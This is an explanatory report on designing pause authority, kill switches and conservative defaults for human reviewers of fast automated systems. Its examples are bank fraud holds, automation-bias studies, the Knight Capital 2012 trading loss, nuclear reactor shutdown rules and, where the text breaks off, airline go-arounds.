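# Pause authority and conservative defaults in the human oversight of time-sensitive automated decisions

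## Why a reviewer needs decisions made in advance

Automated systems approve payments, sort medical images, rank job seekers and place orders on stock exchanges, and the organisations that run them usually assign a person to monitor them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the European Union's institutions, describes an arrangement in which at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Here, a reviewer is anyone whose job is to watch, approve or stop the system's decisions while it runs.

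Many of these systems act faster than a reviewer can think, so an organisation that relies on them has to make several decisions before anything goes wrong. It has to decide which role has pause authority, the power to halt a system without asking anyone first, and which observable sign, or trigger, permits or requires the halt. It also has to choose a conservative default, the action taken when no valid human decision arrives in time, to limit irreversible harm. The written instructions that contain these decisions are called a playbook.

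A bank transfer shows the problem on a small scale. A customer orders a payment of £10,000 to an account she has never paid before, and the bank's fraud model flags it thirty seconds before the money leaves. The account may belong to a fraudster who has talked her into paying, or to the builder who has just finished her roof. Someone in the bank's fraud team would have to notice the alert, work out which it is and cancel the payment if necessary, all in half a minute. (The thirty seconds are illustrative, as are the other timings and costs attached to this transfer below.)

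Under the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a British bank with reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the payer may hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. Previously, banks had to process or decline a transfer by the end of the next business day, according to the BBC's *Banks to put four-day hold on suspicious payments*.

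### Four acts that are easy to confuse

Staff at the bank might call almost anything that happens next "stopping the payment". The phrase covers at least four different acts, and a playbook that doesn't distinguish between them will leave gaps.

A pause is a temporary halt that someone orders and someone can later lift. At a bank, it can cover one transfer, all transfers to the same account, or the whole instant-payment service. Restart authority is the right to lift a pause, and it may belong to a different role from the right to order one.

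A conservative default, which the bank chose months earlier, takes effect when nobody answers the alert. If the default is to hold the transfer, the customer sees the same thing she would see if a reviewer had paused it. The difference matters inside the bank, because the person who ordered a pause knows why it began and can say when it should end. When the software holds a transfer by default, nobody is in that position unless the playbook assigns someone.

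Fallback mode is how the service runs while the automated system is paused. Suppose a bank's fraud model starts flagging every payment to one electricity company, and the bank takes the model offline. Staff might then telephone customers about large payments and let small ones through under a lower limit. Without a fallback mode, the bank would have to choose between letting every payment through unchecked and blocking them all.

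Revocation withdraws an approval. The bank may have put the payee on the customer's trusted list, a standing approval that lets transfers to that account go out without a fresh check each time. Taking the payee off the list governs later transfers but does not necessarily recall the one already in the queue, so an employee who only revokes the approval may find the next morning that the money has gone. The opposite mistake is to pause the transfer but leave the payee on the trusted list, with the same privileges once somebody lifts the pause.

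### When there is time for a human decision

Whether a reviewer can prevent the harm at all is a matter of addition. Human review can work only if

*detection time + review time + stop latency < decision window.*

The decision window runs from the first sign of a problem to the moment when it is too late to prevent the harm. Detection time runs from the same first sign until a reviewer notices the alert. Review time is the time the reviewer needs to decide, and stop latency is the time from the order to stop until the system's effects in the world end.

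In the bank's case the window is 30 seconds. If detection takes 5 seconds and a cancellation takes 3 seconds to reach the payment system, 22 seconds remain for review. A reviewer who wants to read the account history and telephone the customer needs about 90 seconds, so her decision arrives 68 seconds late. By then the software has already carried out its default, the action it takes when nobody answers, and her decision has no effect. Even a bank that never chose a default has one, because payment software sends any payment that nobody stops.

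Typical times can hide failures of this kind. If the bank trims the review to a 20-second look at the screen, the total is 28 seconds, which barely meets the condition. But if two alerts arrive together when only one person is on shift, one of the transfers waits 20 seconds for review, and its total of 48 seconds fails the condition. The total has to meet the condition even in a busy hour when the desk is short-staffed. If it doesn't, the playbook should treat the default as the real decision for that hour.

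Faster alerts and a faster cancel button help a little. Shortening the review also helps, but it sacrifices the judgement the reviewer is there to provide. Holding the transfer by default instead extends the time for a decision from seconds to days, so a transfer that would have gone through before anyone could review it can wait overnight for a half-hour telephone call.

The FCA attached conditions to the delay. A bank must have its grounds for suspicion by the end of the business day after it received the order, and must tell the customer about the delay by the same deadline unless the law forbids it or the customer comes under suspicion. It may use the delay only to contact the customer or others who can help it decide, and must execute the payment as soon as it has established that it should. During the consultation, some firms asked what to do if they were still suspicious at the end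 of the fourth day but had no new information. The FCA answered that a decision to delay does not change the terms on which a firm may refuse a payment. The bank therefore faces another deadline when the hold ends, and it needs a default for that one too.

### Choosing the default

Holding a payment and releasing it can both go wrong, and the choice between them depends on the price of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the action is harmful, *C* the cost of wrongly holding a harmless action, and *L* the loss from wrongly releasing a harmful one. If the bank holds, it expects to lose (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it releases, it expects to lose *p* × *L*. Holding is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *C* is less than *p* × *L*, which rearranges to

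*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If wrongly holding a payment costs £200 in staff time and customer trouble, and releasing a fraudulent one loses £10,000, the bank should hold flagged payments when *p*, the proportion that are fraudulent, exceeds 200 / 10,200, or about 2%. It should therefore hold them even if 49 flags out of 50 are false alarms. If 3% of 1,000 flagged payments are fraudulent, holding them all costs 970 × £200 = £194,000, and releasing them all costs 30 × £10,000 = £300,000. If only 1% are fraudulent, holding them all costs £198,000, and releasing them all costs £100,000.

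The derivation assumes that a hold prevents the whole loss, which is optimistic. Firms told the FCA that a customer who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by paying through another bank. If holding saves only half the money on average, the benefit of a correct hold falls to £5,000 and the threshold rises to 200 / 5,200, or 3.8%. The threshold also rises if losses can be reversed afterwards, because *L* counts only the money that is not recovered. If the bank could recover nine-tenths of a stolen payment, *L* would be £1,000 and the threshold nearly 17%.

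It is harder to decide whose costs to count in *C* and *L*. A bank that holds a payment owes its customer the interest and charges that result directly from the delay, but not wider losses. The FCA's example of a wider loss is an investment that the customer could not make in time. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse victims of this type of fraud, so they bear at least part of *L*. Suppose the £10,000 is the last instalment on a house purchase, and a missed deadline would cost the buyer £4,000. If the bank counts only its own outlay of, say, £20, its threshold is 0.2%. If the buyer's £4,000 is included, the threshold is about 29%. A payment with a 5% chance of being fraudulent would be held under the first threshold and released under the second, and the bank and the buyer could each call their own choice the cautious one.

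The scope of the halt also changes *C*. Suppose a company's payroll run of 400 wages contains one suspicious entry of £10,000. Holding the whole run for a day, at £50 of hardship and complaint per employee, costs £20,000 and makes sense only if the probability of fraud is above two-thirds. Holding only the suspicious entry costs £50 and makes sense if that probability is above half of one per cent. If a playbook offers only a full halt, reviewers have to weigh the cost of stopping everything against every small doubt.

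In some systems, nobody can undo the effects of a halt. If a hospital ventilator shuts down because its software has detected an anomaly, the shutdown endangers the patient. The conservative default there is to keep the patient breathing on simple settings and sound an alarm. "Stop when in doubt" is a reasonable default only where waiting does little harm and someone can resume the work later without damage.

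Organisations seldom know *p* and *L* precisely, but for a single decision they only need to know which side of the threshold they are on. The bank can at least estimate *p* from its own records. The FCA expects firms to record the grounds for each delay, its length, the value of the payment and whether they completed or refused it, and a year of such records would give a rough *p* for each kind of alert. Banks also face a legal constraint that the cost rule leaves out. In the FCA's view, "reasonable grounds" means an objective factual foundation and more than speculation, and an unusual payment is at first only a reason to enquire further. A 2% chance of fraud might justify a hold under the cost rule and still be too low for the bank to hold the payment lawfully.

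### What a hurried reviewer adds

Instead of placing a hold, the bank could ask its reviewer to decide within the 22 seconds available. The usefulness of that decision depends on how people treat a machine's output when they are in a hurry.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The bank's reviewer makes an error of commission when she cancels the builder's payment because its fraud score was high, and an error of omission when she lets a fraudulent payment through unread because its score was low.

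Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 members of the public to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and answered again, with as much time as they liked for both answers. They knew that the system was right on 92.3% of the 78 pairs. Seeing its verdicts raised their average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. They changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after a 2-second look and on 14.8% after a 10-second look, a statistically significant difference. Part of this difference arose because first answers after shorter looks were less accurate and so disagreed with the system more often.

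On the six pairs that the system got wrong, its advice lowered accuracy at every viewing time. Between first and final answer, accuracy fell by 44% after 2 seconds' viewing, 45% after 5 seconds' and 31% after 10 seconds'. The differences between viewing times were not statistically significant, although the larger falls at 2 and 5 seconds are consistent with more errors getting through under time pressure. With two system errors in each condition, the experiment had little chance of detecting such an effect. An earlier run by the same team, using faces that proved too easy, also found no significant effects.

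The participants in that experiment were not professionals, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who were, nearly all of them pathologists. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI prediction on the screen. Half the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown. The AI reduced the average error with or without the countdown. But in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), participants replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one after seeing a wrong prediction. A judgement counted as correct if it fell on the right side of the 25% threshold that one form of DNA sequencing requires. These cases were split evenly, 19 with the countdown and 19 without. Participants replaced a wrong judgement with a correct one after seeing a correct prediction only 29 times.

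The experts did move further toward the AI's figure with the countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), their average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. In the 38 cases where the AI's figure misled them, the average error was 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it, though Rosbach and colleagues present this last comparison as descriptive only. They add that real pressure in a laboratory comes more from the backlog of cases than from a clock on the screen.

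Together, the two experiments make it fairly likely that people rely more on a machine when time is short. Neither shows that people accept wrong advice more often under time pressure, so it would be a mistake to base a playbook on that assumption.

Reviewers can also fail by ignoring good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the West Point military academy and 702 young members of the public 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then showed them advice from an AI or a human analyst. On the easier aircraft, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. The design cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. It also cannot isolate the effect of time pressure, because all participants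 were under it.

The wider evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not, with weaker evidence or none where specialists did a task from their own work. However, one experiment with specialists found a strong effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, to establish the system's credibility, which put the radiologists in much the same position as a reviewer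 whose system has been right all year.

In the face-matching experiment, people scored 78.9% with the machine's help, while the machine alone would have scored 92.3%. This may be the most useful result for the bank. The people had no information that the system lacked, so each time they overruled it they were more likely to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one. A reviewer who glances at the same transaction data as the fraud model is in the same position. Telephoning the customer and asking who told her to make the payment takes minutes, but it gives the reviewer information the model cannot have. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of AI in emergency medicine, also cites earlier findings that people follow a machine less blindly when they have enough time after seeing its advice. The added information and the added time both favour the hold and the telephone call over the 22-second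 glance.

### The authority and the means to override

Having time to review a decision helps little if the reviewer isn't allowed to act on it. The EDPS's list of mistaken assumptions about human oversight includes the beliefs that reviewers have the authority to overrule the system, that they have workable mechanisms for doing so, and that they know when to intervene.

Its example on authority is the British exams regulator Ofqual, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The case is an imperfect fit for time-sensitive review, since an advisory group does not monitor decisions as they are issued. But it shows that an organisation can have experts close to a system, none of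 whom can stop it.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Client advisers had the formal right to change the category, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines on when and how to override the algorithm. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In terms of the timing condition, the workload used up the review time. More time would not have solved the problem with the managers, because an adviser who needs her manager's approval for each override does not have pause authority, even if she has the formal right to change the category.

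Failures in the control mechanisms are harder to notice. The EDPS notes that controls may be slow or unclear and that many systems give automation priority over manual input. A stop button that sits six screens deep or needs a colleague's password increases stop latency. An organisation can measure the added delay only by timing the whole sequence with a real person at the desk.

The EDPS also observes that reviewers hesitate to intervene because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. That fear can be reasonable. Under the cost rule with a threshold of 2%, a reviewer who pauses exactly when she should may be stopping something harmless as often as 49 times in 50. At that rate, the false alarms will tire her, and nearly all of her correct pauses will look like mistakes the next morning. If her employer judges her by how each case turned out, she will learn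 to stop pausing. Her employer has to decide beforehand to judge each pause by what she could see when she ordered it, and tell her so in writing.

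## Knight Capital, 2012: a trading system nobody had been told when to disconnect

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital Americas, a stockbroker in Jersey City, lost more than $460 million after one of its systems flooded the American stock market with orders for about 45 minutes. Senior staff saw unusual positions building up as soon as the market opened. But the company had no written instructions for such an event, and its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading.

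The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, reconstructed the events in its 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

### One server out of eight

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012. Its automated router, SMARS, handled roughly a tenth of Knight's trading. SMARS split customer orders ("parent" orders) into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues based on how many shares were available there.

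In July 2012, Knight was preparing its router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would handle small investors' orders from 1 August. Its programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. The programmers meant to delete the old code so that the flag would start the new function instead.

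Power Peg originally relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's program and did not retest Power Peg. If Power Peg were switched on again, it would keep sending orders indefinitely.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. The company did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission. In the SEC's view, a written rule requiring a simple double-check could have prevented what followed.

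The first signs were e-mails that an internal system began sending at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened. They named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 a group of Knight's staff had received 97 of them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault. Knight had plenty of time to respond, but it had never made these messages a trigger for any action.

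### Repairs on a running system

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders in rapid sequence, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's order system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per customer order and about 1,500 a second (calculated from the SEC's figures).

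By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in 74 others. Dividing its eventual loss on these positions by the 45 minutes gives an average of $10.2 million a minute. This is only a rough guide, because the loss came from the positions Knight was left with, which may not have grown steadily.

Staff first saw the problem in an internal account called the 33 Account. A router that keeps trading after an order is complete produces trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order, and this account held such trades. But it also held positions from other sources, so the people watching it could not quickly tell where the unmatched trades came from.

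Knight then relied mainly on its technology team, which tried to identify and fix the problem while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault from one server to all eight. Customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set, and without the new code, the flag switched on Power Peg. Removing the code had looked sensible because it was a few days old, the trouble had started on its first day of real use, and going back to the previous version is a common repair.

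The SEC does not say when the team took this step, so the share of the loss it caused is unknown. If the team had disconnected the router first, the same wrong guess would have caused no trading losses. This is the case for pausing before diagnosing, since people looking for a fault under pressure will often guess wrong. A pause would have delayed the trades of the router's customers, and it could have made the fault harder to find, because some faults appear only under live orders. However, Knight's technicians already had 97 e-mails naming the function that was causing the trouble.

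### What the monitoring screen left out

Knight's main tool for monitoring risk was PMON, a program that showed positions after trades had taken place. It relied entirely on people watching it and raised no automatic alerts about the company's financial exposure. It also did not display the limits for each account, so a viewer had to know the limit to see that an account had exceeded it. When trading was heavy, PMON fell behind and its reports became inaccurate, as happened that morning.

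The 33 Account had a limit of $2 million. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average ($6.65 billion over 2,700 seconds), so at that rate the account would have passed its limit within the first second. Someone who remembered the limit had good reason for alarm almost at once. But exceeding it did not automatically trigger anything, because Knight had not connected either PMON or the account's limit to the software that sent orders.

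The company had built such a connection for one of its trading groups, whose strategies shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The router capped the price of a parent order at 9.5% away from the best price in the market, but the cap did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included all 212 orders.

An earlier accident could have prompted a wider check. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate quotes on Monday morning, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the controls on the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider broadly whether its controls would stop erroneous orders that came from other systems or had other causes.

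### When to disconnect

According to the SEC, Knight should have told its technicians clearly when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The SEC did not find that they lacked permission to disconnect the router. Even with full pause authority, a technician would still have had to decide, from inaccurate figures, whether to cut off a system that carried at least 1% of US share trading.

Suppose that wrongly disconnecting the router for ten minutes would have cost Knight $2 million in lost business and compensation (an illustrative figure). Leaving the faulty router connected cost an average of about $102 million every ten minutes. Under the cost rule from the previous section, disconnecting was then the cheaper choice if the probability of a serious fault exceeded 2 / (2 + 102), or about 2%. The staff watching the 33 Account probably had reason to put the probability much higher.

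Nobody at Knight could have done this calculation at 9:31, because nobody yet knew how fast the losses were growing. The company could have done it months earlier and used the result to write an instruction to disconnect the router, before looking for the cause, if the 33 Account exceeded its limit by a factor of ten. A technician could have followed that instruction without estimating anything.

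### Rules on stopping orders

A rule meant to prevent such accidents was already in force. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. It applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges and other trading venues. Their controls must block orders that would exceed pre-set total credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the broker itself. They must also block erroneous orders by rejecting those that have an unusual price or size or appear to be duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

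A capital threshold linked to the order system is a conservative default because it stops orders without waiting for anyone to notice a problem. If Knight had set a limit of $100 million on unintended positions, the router would have reached it after about 40 seconds, assuming positions grew at their average rate. The company would have lost about $7 million if losses grew in proportion to positions. Both figures are calculated from an illustrative limit.

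When the rule came in, Knight reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied it. It listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The SEC based its finding about disconnecting on the rule's general requirement for adequate controls and supervisory procedures, so an American broker still has to write its own instructions for what to do when a system fails.

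European rules are more specific about the stop itself. The main text is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 19 July 2016 supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU, generally known as RTS 6. Article 12 requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it is connected to, an ability the regulation calls "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, which lets it cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest in place.

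The EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm may combine switches with procedures instead of connecting everything to a single button. A single decision must still be able to withdraw all of the firm's orders or any part of them. A kill function that needs three departments to agree would fail this test, no matter how fast its software was.

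RTS 6 does not specify which role must hold the kill function. Article 2 requires compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the rules, either to have direct access to it or to be in contact at all times with the people who do. They must also be in contact at all times with whoever is responsible for each trading system. Risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge the people responsible for the algorithms if trading becomes disorderly, but the regulation does not specify whether the operator must act on a call from compliance. Each firm should settle both points in the policy on using the kill function that Article 14 requires it to write.

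Other articles deal with weaknesses much like Knight's:

- Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average rate, five seconds was enough for about 7,400 trades (arithmetic).
- Firms must periodically test their contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that staff with the necessary authority can reach each other in time in an emergency.
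- After a set number of repeated executions of a strategy, the trading system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated member of staff switches it on again.

The last requirement gives restart authority to a named person, even though no human ordered the pause.

### What cancelling cannot undo

A firm may be unable to cancel its own orders, for example because a fault has disabled its systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, which the FCA, the British regulator, reproduces in its Handbook, requires trading venues to have their own kill function. A venue may cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks it to because it is technically unable to delete them, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or if the venue's operator or the regulator has suspended the member. The venue can also suspend a member's access on its own initiative or at the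 request of others, including the member.

A venue might not quickly recognise a fault like Knight's. It sees the child orders it receives, but normally not the parent order that would show they are surplus, or the orders sent to its competitors. The member firm is better placed to recognise the fault, so its playbook should include the venue's emergency number and name the person authorised to call it.

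Both kinds of kill function act only on orders that are still waiting to be filled. Knight's router was completing about 1,500 trades a second and would have sent new orders straight after a cancellation, so staff would have had to disconnect it as well. Even then, Knight would have kept the shares it had already bought and still owed those it had sold short. The table shows the positions and losses Knight would have been left with if staff had stopped the router earlier, assuming that both grew steadily over the 45 minutes.

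| Router stopped after | Unwanted positions | Eventual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $0.15 billion | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $0.74 billion | $51 million |
| 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
| 20 minutes | $3.0 billion | $204 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The assumption of steady growth is crude. The fault spread to more servers during the morning, so the early losses may have been smaller than the table shows. Even so, a stop after 20 minutes would have saved a great deal of money but still left Knight with billions of dollars in unwanted positions.

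Knight could not have relied on the exchanges to cancel those trades. The European regulation requires a venue to be able to cancel completed transactions when its own trading system or its mechanisms for managing volatility malfunction, but here the fault lay with the broker. Venues must also publish a cancellation policy, which may cover other cases, but a firm would be unwise to rely on that.

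Getting rid of the positions is expensive because the faulty trading has already moved the prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. A firm that has pushed a price up by buying will probably have to sell for less. The $460 million doesn't include the effects on other traders, some of whom got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some better. A playbook that ends with the kill switch doesn't cover who then sells which positions, or how fast. RTS 6 requires firms to plan how they will manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown, and to be able to shut down without causing disorderly trading.

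The decision window for any single trade is a fraction of a second, too short for a reviewer to intervene. A human stop can limit the total damage, but preventing the first unwanted trade requires a check that runs before the order leaves the firm. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes a similar check, in which the firm compares the running total of the child orders with the parent order to avoid loops in the algorithm.

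Such a check would probably have stopped Power Peg once each customer's order was complete. It would not have stopped the October 2011 accident, when the orders came from stale test data and there were no customer orders to compare them with. A limit on positions or losses would have caught both, though only after some damage. A firm needs this general limit as well as the specific check, because it can only design specific checks for faults it foresees.

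### Who owns the controls

The binding rules appear to have changed little in 2026. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, still has a chapter on the market access rule in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). British law retains the EU's Article 12, *Kill functionality*, in the same words. In July 2026 the FCA opened a consultation, *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026), which runs until 16 October. According to the law firm A&O Shearman in *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* (2026), the proposals include moving provisions from the British version of the regulation on trading venues into the FCA's rulebook. The firm expects a final policy in the first half of 2027.

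ESMA's briefing of February 2026 is not binding either, but it goes further than RTS 6 on who should control a stop. It distinguishes soft blocks, which are warnings a trader may override, from hard blocks, which a trader may not override alone. Any change to a hard block's limits should involve risk management and compliance. The people who monitor trading alongside the trader must be independent of the trader, and ESMA does not count the head of the trading desk as independent. ESMA also doubts that an IT department has the powers and procedures to challenge a trader, which is a reason not to leave an incident mainly to the technology team, as Knight did. If an outside company supplies the algorithm, the firm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

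The British FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) suggests that some firms have still not settled these questions. The FCA examined ten firms that trade with their own money, using their self-assessments, further data and meetings. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and most had documented procedures for installing new algorithms. In some cases, however, responsibility for the controls before and after trading was poorly defined and undocumented. Some firms had no formal procedure for installing algorithms, the stage at which Knight's technician missed a server, and these firms often left it unclear who was responsible for important steps.

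The FCA does not say how many firms had each weakness, and ten firms are too few to represent the industry. It also does not report on kill functions, so its findings are only indirectly relevant to pause authority. The most relevant finding is that the better inventories of algorithms named each algorithm's owner and the people approved to operate it, while some firms' inventories did not name the operators. If an algorithm at one of those firms malfunctioned, a risk manager could not learn from the inventory whom to call.

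## Nuclear reactors and airliner landings: written stop rules, followed and ignored

Unlike Knight Capital, which had no written instruction for disconnecting its router, US nuclear plants and the world's airlines have written rules on when to stop. A plant's licence sets how long the reactor may run with a given piece of safety equipment out of order, and how quickly staff must shut the reactor down once that time runs out. An airline's manual tells pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise out of position below a set height. Nuclear plants appear to follow their rule routinely, but airline crews follow theirs in about 3% of the cases where it applies.

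### A clock for each fault

A reactor's technical specifications, which form part of its licence, set the rules for its equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes templates for them. The 2021 edition of its *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse plants consists mostly of limiting conditions for operation (LCOs). An LCO states which equipment must work or what range a measurement must stay within. A table then lists the ways a plant could fail to meet the LCO. For each of these conditions, it gives a required action and a completion time, which is the time allowed for that action.

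In one worked example in the template, staff have seven days to repair a broken pump. If they fail, they must bring the reactor to Mode 3 (hot standby) within 6 hours and to Mode 5 (cold shutdown) within 36. In hot standby the chain reaction has stopped but the plant is still hot. Both periods start when the seven days run out, so a crew that reaches hot standby after 3 hours has 33 hours left to reach cold shutdown.

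The repair clock normally starts when a senior licensed operator on the shift determines that the plant does not meet a limiting condition for operation (LCO). A reluctant operator could delay this decision, but the operator only has to judge whether equipment such as a pump works. The specifications already state when a broken pump requires a shutdown, so nobody has to weigh the lost income when the deadline arrives.

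A table cannot cover every combination of faults, and the one in this example has no entry for two broken pumps. LCO 3.0.3 fills such gaps. It applies when a plant does not meet an LCO and the table provides no action for the situation, or staff have not completed the action it provides. Suppose a second pump fails at noon on Monday:

| Time allowed | What staff must have done | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
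| 1 hour | Begun to act | Monday, 1 p.m. |
| 7 hours | Reached Mode 3 (hot standby) | Monday, 7 p.m. |
| 13 hours | Reached Mode 4 (hot shutdown) | Tuesday, 1 a.m. |
| 37 hours | Reached Mode 5 (cold shutdown) | Wednesday, 1 a.m. |

An NRC version from 1980 also allowed 37 hours in total, but only one hour to reach hot standby. The current version leaves more time to reduce power gradually.

If staff repair the second pump by Monday evening, they may call off the shutdown, but the first pump's clock has kept running. If that pump failed at noon on the previous Thursday, its seven days still end this Thursday at noon. If staff repair the first pump instead, they gain at most 24 extra hours for the second. Under the template, plants must also limit the total time they spend in a sequence of alternating failures. Otherwise, staff could keep repairing one system just after the other breaks, and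 run the reactor indefinitely without ever having both in order.

A running plant may continue for days with one broken pump. But before a plant that has shut down can start up with the same fault, LCO 3.0.4 requires staff to assess the risk and decide that it is acceptable, unless the specifications allow unlimited operation with that fault or make a specific exception.

### Automatic and manual shutdown

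Some faults leave no time for these procedures. A separate reactor trip system monitors the plant and automatically drops the control rods into the core when a measurement passes its set point. This is the only mechanism described so far that is a conservative default in the full sense, because a completion time still relies on people to carry out the shutdown. In the Westinghouse template, each rod must fall almost to the bottom within 2.2 seconds, though individual plants may replace that value. Whenever staff have removed the reactor's head, they must time the fall before restarting, which measures part of the stop latency on the real equipment.

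The control room also has a manual trip. By long-standing industry practice, a licensed operator who believes the reactor is in danger may use it without waiting for a set point to be reached or a completion time to expire. Federal regulations (eCFR) require each operator to hold an individual licence from the NRC, so the regulator has checked the qualifications of anyone with this pause authority.

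The automatic trip responds to dangers that instruments can measure but people would notice too late, and the operator can act on dangers the instruments miss. Completion times apply to a slower problem, the loss of backup equipment while the reactor itself runs normally and everyone would prefer to keep it running.

Even after a perfect trip, a reactor is still dangerous because its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the plant needs working pumps long afterwards. The coldest shutdown state isn't necessarily the best one to wait in. The NRC (2007) invited comments on letting some plants end a required shutdown in a warmer state while they made short repairs, provided they assessed and managed the risk.

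### Permission to break the rule

The people who write a rule years in advance will sometimes get it wrong, and US law provides for this. Under paragraph (x) of section 50.54 in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.54), a plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence or technical specifications if

- there is an emergency,
- the public's health and safety immediately need the action, and
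- no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.

The last condition requires the people on shift to prove only that no permitted action was apparent at the time, not that none existed.

At an operating reactor, paragraph (y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the departure, as the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains. A senior operator is already on shift, so nobody has to call an executive. A parallel provision in the eCFR, for plants licensed under the newer Part 53, repeats the conditions and also lets a "generally licensed reactor operator" approve the departure.

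An operator who uses this power might still fear punishment. When the commissioners approved the proposed rule, Commissioner Roberts noted that the NRC should carefully consider the circumstances before taking enforcement action over such a departure. His remark, made before the first case arose, addressed the risk that operators would be judged in hindsight, though it did not promise them immunity.

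A plant may also face a required shutdown that would bring no safety benefit, outside an emergency. The NRC can then decide not to enforce the requirement, using the procedure described in its *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants*. The shift can break the rule on its own authority to protect the public, but the plant must ask the NRC if it only wants to avoid an unnecessary shutdown.

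### The go-around

Airline pilots have far less time. In a stabilised approach, the aircraft is on the correct path, at the correct speed and rate of descent, with its wheels, flaps and engine thrust set for landing and its checklists complete. The crew must achieve this by a set height, called the gate. The Flight Safety Foundation's 2000 guidance sets the gate at 1,000 feet above the ground when pilots are flying on instruments in poor visibility, and 500 feet in clear conditions. If the aircraft is unstable at the gate or becomes unstable below it, most airlines require a go-around, in which the crew add power, climb away and try again.

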